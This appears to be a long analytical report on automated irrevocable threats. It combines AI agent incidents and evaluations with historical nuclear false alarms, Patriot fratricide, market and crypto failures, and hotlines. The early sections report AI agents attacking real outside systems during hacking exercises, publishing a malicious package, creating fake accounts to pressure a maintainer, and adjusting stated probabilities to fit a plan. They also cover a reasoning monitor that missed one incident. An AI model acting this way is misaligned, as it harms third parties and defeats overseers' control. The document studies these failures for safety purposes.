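Anthropic deliberately made the first stage loose, because a second stage would check its results and a false flag did little harm. An irrevocable trigger has no second stage, so all the checking has to happen before it registers. A less thorough search wasn't safe either, since an earlier, hastier one had missed one of the four incidents.

Models can also make mistakes when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) asked models that read text and pictures to judge events in a simple simulated world, where the right answer was known from the simulator. In one case, a model's verdict on the same events depended on whether it saw them in one combined picture or in separate ones. In another, the verdict was wrong and stayed the same however the evidence changed. *Humanity's First Exam* gives a rough measure of this inconsistency. The least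 consistent model it tested got nearly 99% of the question families right at least once, but only 18.6% right every time.

### Scores that claim too much

The model's scores must be calibrated for a threshold of 0.95 to mean that the battery fires only when a crossing is at least 95% likely. In a calibrated model, about 95% of the readings scored at 0.95 are genuine crossings.

Language models have often been badly calibrated on hard questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors tested this in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Most of the models had calibration errors above 70%, which is roughly the error of a model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and gets 15% of them right. These were older models facing questions chosen for their difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current model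 would perform on a familiar task. It is more relevant to cases where something unfamiliar appears on the camera.

Engineers can correct overconfident scores by comparing them with what happened and rescaling them. But this requires data from many real crossings, and there are few of those when deterrence works.

### Agents that misjudge their whole situation

A more capable system can read each signal correctly and still misunderstand its situation. This happened in the four incidents that Anthropic found, all during exercises in which Claude's task was to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real companies and other outsiders. The trigger was "this system is a target in the exercise", and the models detected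 it in systems that were not targets.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public repository from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic's first account, in July, attributed the attacks mainly to this mistaken belief. By September the company had tested that explanation and found it too generous. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one item at a time and without the history, the copies judged that 79% of the items came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its steps. It could interpret the evidence correctly in isolation, but not when it was partway through a plan that depended on a different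 interpretation.

The model's stated probabilities followed the same pattern. When a researcher asked how likely it was that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. The researcher then asked why it was going ahead, and the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and carried on. The battery is supposed to act according to its score, but the model seems to have changed its estimate to fit what it already planned to do, and no threshold can guard against that.

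Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to what the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, responded to different evidence than Mythos 5 did.

| What the researchers added | Model | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | No clear change in how often it went ahead |
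| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | Opus 4.7 | It acted against the company's site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | 23% of runs, nearly all limited to reading |
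| An operator's note forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | 0% of runs |

Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part, so more proof that the company existed made no difference. To prevent such errors, an owner has to know which belief the agent's decision depends on, and that may become clear only afterwards.

Two of the incidents also show what can happen when an agent has no way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but another configuration error kept the abort command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. In the other incident, an internal research model went looking for new targets after its original one shut down. When researchers replayed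 that moment and gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty, it used the command within four turns every time.

### When the model has the right answer and attacks anyway

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that misperception may not be the whole problem and that telling a model the truth may not solve it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

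Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. On long tasks, models periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited its summary to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

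After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

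This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the upload. Where the information appeared may partly explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the exercise's limits made Mythos 5 stop immediately 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest output, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. The incidents and the wording also differed, so this is only a guess, but it would mean that a warning becomes less effective as the agent continues its task.

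The owner of an automated threat therefore needs more than a better sensor. Even if the sensor is right and the agent, when asked, correctly reports that nobody has crossed the line, the agent may still fire because it was already preparing to. Testers who only question the agent would not discover this.

Newer models did better. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognized more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

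OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which was correct because the scenarios were simulated. But an agent that treated a real crossing the same way might dismiss it as a drill, and a neighbour who knew this would have less reason to believe the threat.

### Planted evidence and shared mistakes

A third party who would gain from a war between the state and its neighbour may also want to set off the trigger. They could imitate a crossing, and with a learned trigger they have a new way to do it, because they need only produce whatever the model has learned to respond to.

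The incidents suggest that very little text can be enough to change a model's judgment or behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer as simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many real programmers keep such a file, and anyone could add one. In Anthropic's replays, a one-line banner cut Opus 4.7's rate of action from 69% to 23%. The banner was true in substance, but the model could not check it, and a false one might work as well in the other direction. Neither study tested deliberate deception, so these results show only how much can depend on text that an outsider could write.

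Mistakes become more dangerous when several systems share them. Suppose two rival states each have a detector that misfires about once a century. If the errors are independent, both detectors misfire in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the states have bought similar models and the same unusual event fools both, they could misfire together as often as once a century. Each side's preparations would then seem to confirm the other's alarm.

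There is some evidence that models share mistakes. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all seven models they questioned, from two rival developers, used some of them. Every invalid argument they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so polling several models would give false reassurance.

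A second model that checks the first can be misled too. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The 79% figure suggests that giving a fresh copy of the model the raw evidence, without the first model's account of it, could be another safeguard.

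### Do people catch the machine's errors?

Many proposals put a person between the detector and the weapon, like the officer in the earlier example who could stop the battery. She protects the neighbour only if she notices when the machine is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, leads her to let false alarms through. If she instead has *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to rely on it less than its accuracy justifies, she may stop the guns after real crossings as well as after false alarms.

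In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Participants made their own identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A reviewer might therefore perform worse after a short course on the new system than with no course.

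Military training seems to help people judge how far to trust an algorithm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability. This may be because all cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but the study can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none of them had to decide in a real crisis.

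Both experiments also asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. But an officer on duty usually hears the alarm first, which may make it harder for her to form an independent view. Designers could copy the experiments by showing her the raw picture before the machine's answer, if there is time.

Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The battery's detector would look extremely accurate because it would stay silent for years while the neighbour complied. The officer would learn to trust it, even though almost every alarm is false when the deterrent works. If years of silence led her to catch only three false alarms in ten instead of nine, mistaken executions would rise from one in a thousand years to one in about 143 years.

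## What automatic response systems have done when their signals were wrong

Real people have been in a position like that of the officer who can stop the coastal battery. Several times during the Cold War and once soon after it, warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack. None of these systems could launch weapons on its own, so people had to decide whether the alarms were real.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

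On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. Its computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to the alarm to President Carter in the memos collected as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, noticed that the data conflicted. NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. The officers conferred and dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment slightly later,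 at eight minutes.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter at the time that no nuclear forces had done so.

Brown also told Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), later reported that investigators had spent four months trying to reproduce the exact fault and failed. He could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

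### June 1980: a false alarm that lasted 33 minutes

A faulty chip caused the next serious false alarm, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other command centres a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they couldn't see the error.

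The timeline below comes mainly from Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs it from official accounts that sometimes conflict.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
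| About 2:29 | The crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference, and his screen soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders |
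| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and officers at different posts saw different attacks.

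Even so, the response continued. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer upgraded the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other procedures, which is why the aircraft took off in the Pacific. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and argues that the officers could have ended the incident much earlier if they had relied less on their checklists.

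Three days later the problem recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command centres had ended their conference.

A weapon set to fire automatically when the Strategic Air Command's screen showed an attack would have fired on both days. It might also have fired on 28 May, when the screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

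### How close the American alarms came to a launch

Opinions differed on how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented "any irrevocable reaction". But GAO, the government's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. GAO (1985) later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". After the 46-cent chip failed, repairs and new test facilities cost over $16 million.

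A well-known story about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, makes the danger sound greater. According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but the story is second-hand.

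In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officials might have been more nervous if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

People deserve only some of the credit for stopping these alarms. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he usually had to compare NORAD's processed warning with data directly from the sensors. A computer following the same rule would have rejected the November and June alarms without human help.

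The rule would have helped less when the sensors had detected something real. In October 1979, a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling from orbit and reported it as a missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

Hart and Goldwater's figures give an idea of how much sorting the officers did. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,850 conferences about missile warnings, many of them routine. Of these, 147 concerned possible threats to North America, four led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the level that would have included the president. Over those 18 months, a weapon that fired at every possible threat would have fired about twice a week, and one that fired whenever officers called a threat assessment conference would have fired four times.

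This overstates how often a purpose-built automatic weapon would misfire. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and people were there to deal with the resulting false detections. A designer who knew nobody could stop the weapon would choose a stricter trigger.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the duty officer recalls that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Operators watching the satellite picture saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway. Thirty years later, he put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50, and said he became sure he was right only when 23 minutes had passed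 and nothing had happened.

Petrov doubted the warning because a surprise attack seemed unlikely and nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite system was also new and known to be unreliable. Investigators later found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

The BBC suggests that Petrov's decision may have saved the world. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers that an exaggeration. The alarm seems to have gone automatically up the chain to the General Staff, so Petrov was not the only person who could have stopped it. Soviet procedure also did not call for an immediate launch. The leadership would probably have issued at most a "preliminary command", which would allow a launch order to pass through the system but not order a launch itself. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions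 on Soviet soil before launching. Chatham House agrees that the next step would have been a preliminary command, but gives Petrov more credit for preventing it.

In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. The Nuclear Museum notes that it was about the size of an American submarine-launched missile and much larger than Norway's earlier research rockets. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. According to the US military's European Command, President Yeltsin reportedly had ten minutes under Russian doctrine to decide how to respond, but observers quickly saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

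Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin only afterwards. Russia Matters quotes an American expert who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake. Russia has never officially disclosed the details of the incident. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005), the Russian military insisted that the system had stopped the alarm exactly as it was supposed to.

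The 1995 alarm is the hardest of these to filter out with better equipment, because the radar had correctly detected the launch of a large rocket and the missing information was in a letter.

### Perimeter and the human who stayed in it

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as "Dead Hand", is the usual example of a machine that would retaliate by itself, but accounts of it differ. RAND describes it as an automated system that allows Russia to launch without oversight or real-time commands from the leadership. According to Podvig, Perimeter was a set of rockets that could broadcast a launch order directly to missile silos if other communications had failed, and somebody still had to give the order.

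The system required the leadership to first issue the preliminary command, which authorized a reserve command post to act. The people there could order a launch only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. A fault like the one at NORAD could not have met these conditions by itself. How much freedom the people in the reserve post had to refuse is unknown.

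According to Soviet documents that Podvig cites, planners in the 1980s discussed making the last step automatic. They would have switched on this mode during a dangerous period and told the adversary about it. The idea didn't win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

Experience with automatic orders may have been one reason for keeping a person in the system. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Staff at all but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order. In January 1978, a radar commander who was demonstrating his equipment to a visiting official ran a training program without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China, and officers cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed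 impact.

Perimeter also didn't need to act quickly. With it in place, Soviet leaders could expect some missiles to be launched even if the leaders themselves were killed, so they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. They could accept a trigger as strict as actual nuclear explosions because the retaliation it threatened was so large. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The coastal battery could likewise miss half of all crossings and still deter the neighbour, because its weapon was far larger than deterrence required.

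Perimeter was weak as a threat, though, because the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command system to the United States. A commitment can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. The rejected proposal would have made the system both automatic and visible, and therefore much closer to an irrevocable threat.

### Should the United States build one?

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in American military education and research, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States build a system that would use artificial intelligence to detect an attack and direct the nuclear response according to decisions the president had made in advance. They warned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time a president would have to respond, and that an attacker might hope to destroy the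 leadership or its communications before it could order retaliation.

This has some merit. A president choosing a response in peacetime can think for weeks and take advice, while one woken at night may have only minutes. If the system also convinced an adversary that killing the president would achieve nothing, it would remove a reason to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys suggest that automation may make a nuclear threat more believable, at least to some audiences.

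But the proposal shares Perimeter's nickname and lacks its main safeguard, which was that leaders could wait until bombs had exploded before responding. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a faster response, so their system would have to act on warning data, which is where the errors of 1979 and 1980 occurred. It would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

Critics also doubted that the United States needed such a system, because its submarines at sea are hard for an attacker to find. If those submarines can retaliate hours or days later, shorter warning times put less pressure on the president to decide at once. The stronger argument for automation is that submarines deter less if nobody can send them orders, but backup command posts can deal with that problem while leaving the decision to a person.

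Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine, *War on the Rocks*, that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly supported military AI but would pause in one area, nuclear command and control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

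### Patriot: when the operators trusted the machine

Patriot batteries, which defend troops and cities against aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

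In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its investigation of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, few of which were a likely threat in Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not easily check with other units. The crew believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

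The crew had the power to hold fire, but their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not prepare them well to recognize false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a precaution failed in the case of the Hornet. After the Tornado's loss, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire without human action. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the order removed the last safeguard and the system fired immediately. The missile was a false track, and the Hornet was in the way.

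In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review that blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between units, and largely automatic operation. The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that Patriot needed to engage, all of which it engaged.

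The error rate was only about one in 20,000, or two aircraft in 41,000 flights, but enemy missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets in these figures, or 18%. When a threat deters almost everyone, most alarms are false for the same reason, because real attacks are rare. The Board recommended giving operators more control, although the crew that fired on the Tornado already had a veto and didn't use it.

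The NORAD officers and the Patriot crew differed mainly in what they could check. Officers at NORAD and SAC could look at the sensors directly and telephone one another, while the Patriot crew had little to consult except the system that had made the mistake.

### The flash crash and the pauses that followed

Trading programs carry out orders even faster than a Patriot battery. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two main market regulators, explains how this happened.

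At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began rapidly trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The trades were real, but their volume was a poor sign of how many people wanted to buy. In about four and a half minutes, the price of the futures fell more than 5%.

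At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. The pause stopped the fall without anyone having to understand its cause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The pause came too late for many individual shares. With other buyers gone, some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. They could do this because they kept records and had authority over both sides of each trade.

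Regulators responded by pausing trading in any major share whose price moved too far in five minutes. From 2013 they replaced these pauses with price bands, which block trades at prices too far from the recent average. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

Trading pauses can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, the new rules produced nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds whose prices other traders needed to see. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. Traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached the limit. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. As with the twenty fishing boats that crossed together in the earlier example, the safeguard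 failed because people changed their behaviour when they expected it to operate.

A short pause works well in a market because a delay of five seconds or five minutes does most traders little harm. Waiting is more dangerous for a country that believes missiles are ten minutes away.

### Forced sales triggered by a wrong price

Some lending contracts on shared ledgers are closer to an automatic threat. A borrower deposits one digital currency as security and borrows another. If the security's value falls too close to the size of the debt, the contract lets anyone repay part of the debt and take some of the security at a discount. This is called liquidation, and the threat of it protects lenders. It is triggered by a price that the contract receives from outside.

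On 26 November 2020, a lending system called Compound used a wrong price for DAI, a currency designed to be worth one dollar. DAI had briefly risen to about $1.30 on the exchange that Compound used as its main source, but not across the market as a whole. Someone who had borrowed 100 DAI therefore seemed to owe $130, and a deposit of $140 as security suddenly seemed to leave too small a margin. Compound's contract followed its rules correctly, and borrowers lost control of roughly $90 million in security although their real debts had hardly changed.

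A much larger wave of liquidations began on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of positions taken with borrowed money within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Most of these closures resulted from a real, sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices rather than from false prices. The forced sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more forced sales.

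A wrong price did add to the damage at Binance, the largest exchange. Customers there could use a digital dollar called USDe as security, and Binance valued it using trades on its own platform. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other major markets. Binance said the wider market had hit its low before this happened, so the faulty valuation probably didn't start the crash. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million and changed how it calculated the prices.

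Binance could compensate its customers because it is a company with money and a reputation to protect, but a borrower whose collateral is liquidated by a smart contract that nobody controls may have no one to ask for compensation.

### The DAO: reversing an irrevocable ledger

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a shared ledger with its own currency, ether, decided to undo what a contract had done. The contract was the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. It had raised about $150 million from people who understood that the code would control their money.

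When an investor withdrew from the fund, The DAO's code sent the ether first and reduced the investor's recorded balance afterwards. On 17 June, an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, before the balance had changed. The DAO's code checked the recorded balance, which still included the ether already sent, and paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

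Another part of the code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, during which Ethereum's users argued about whether to reverse the theft. Some thought that doing so would defeat the purpose of a ledger that nobody could alter. Others saw no reason to let a thief keep almost a third of the fund because of a programming error. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

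So a commitment on a ledger is irrevocable only while most of the people who run the ledger want it to be. If they might cancel an especially harmful threat, its target has less reason to believe it. But the people who run ledgers rarely intervene. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code and froze more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million at the time. The owners asked for a similar rescue but never got one.

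The DAO's investors also had time to recover their money, because it was still on the ledger after the 33 days it took to organize the reversal. If a contract had instead sent a signal to a weapon, changing the ledger afterwards would not have undone any of the damage.

### How far the record can be trusted

People stopped every one of the nuclear alarms, but there were too few serious cases to show much about how good the safeguards were. We can count eight: the four American threat assessment conferences, the Soviet alarm of January 1978, a similar one in March 1979, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. If each had carried a 31% chance of ending in a launch, all eight would still have ended safely about one time in 20. Podvig's description of the steps that remained before a Soviet launch is better evidence that the risk was much lower than 31%.

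The cases are also a selected sample. If one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no comparable history. Podvig found almost no Soviet documents about accidents and had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. NORAD kept no count of its computer errors before June 1980, though its staff thought there were two or three a year.

The selection works in the other direction for Patriot and the financial systems. People investigate the aircraft that a battery shoots down and the price errors that cost them money. They seldom report on the days when an automatic system worked or the disasters it prevented by acting faster than a person could.

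Few of these systems were meant to make threats. Patriot was built to destroy incoming weapons, and the program that sold futures in 2010 was executing an order. Their histories help to estimate how often a trigger misfires and whether people catch the error, but not how many attacks an irrevocable threat would have deterred. Perimeter might have provided some evidence about deterrence, but the Soviet Union kept it secret and left the final decision to a person.

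## The record of hotlines, recall devices and overrides, and what it suggests for AI agents

The officers at NORAD dismissed its false alarms before anyone had launched a weapon. Governments have also prepared, to some extent, for mistakes that go further or that the other side notices first. Hotlines let one side tell the other what has happened. Rules for ships that meet at sea give commanders time before a close pass turns into a fight. A recall signal or a destruct command can stop a weapon already on its way, but governments have refused to equip their nuclear missiles with either.

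### Informing: a line that also carries threats

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the teletype machines began working on 30 August (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. *In Case of Emergency*, an article for the link's fiftieth anniversary, reports that operators had tested it every hour since it opened.

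Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged twenty messages. President Johnson tried to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. Kosygin complained that Johnson's account of Israel's actions was untrue, then warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union might take military action that could lead to a clash with the United States. Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the territory it wanted. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

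Accounts disagree about the hotline's purpose during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. *In Case of Emergency* lists the war among the crises in which Nixon and Brezhnev used the hotline to ease tension. But Henry Kissinger, who helped draft the American message, wrote in his memoirs that he sent it to keep up the pressure. Kissinger's account is probably the better guide to the senders' intent. President Carter also claimed to have used the hotline for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

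A hotline speeds up both explanations of accidents and threats. It doesn't make an explanation more believable, since a deliberate attacker could send the same one. A message helps more if it contains something the other side can check, such as the time and path of a stray missile.

The message also has to reach whoever is about to act. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice did not reach those people. A fast channel can also lead people to overlook news that arrives more slowly. Miller cites a study of the 1967 crisis which found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

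### When nobody picks up

Some hotlines are agreed on but not set up for years. India and China agreed to one in 2010, but it still seemed to be pending when Miller wrote ten years later. Other hotlines work, but one side may choose not to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. That April, North Korea stopped answering the routine daily calls from South Korea.

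In both cases the people called chose not to answer, and the callers could tell this from the circumstances. A machine waiting for an answer might be unable to tell a refusal from a broken cable or an absent operator.

The busiest line Miller describes connected American and Russian air operations centres, which used it to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. According to press reports from 2017, they sometimes used it ten or twelve times a day. Officers who talk that often will quickly notice when something is wrong with the line and have some idea of what a normal call sounds like.

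### Pausing: the rules for incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes simulated attacks. In May 1967, Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It requires ships that shadow each other to keep far enough away to avoid a collision and to signal their intentions. Crews may not point guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Each side gives several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval officers from both countries meet every year to review what went wrong.

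The agreement doesn't provide for a pause, but keeping ships farther apart gives their captains more time to decide. If two ships are closing at 20 knots, a gap of 500 metres gives the captains about 50 seconds, and a gap of five kilometres gives them about eight minutes. The ban on mock attacks also makes the trigger more reliable without any change to the sensor. If crews never aim at each other in mock attacks, a gun turning towards a ship is stronger evidence of a real one.

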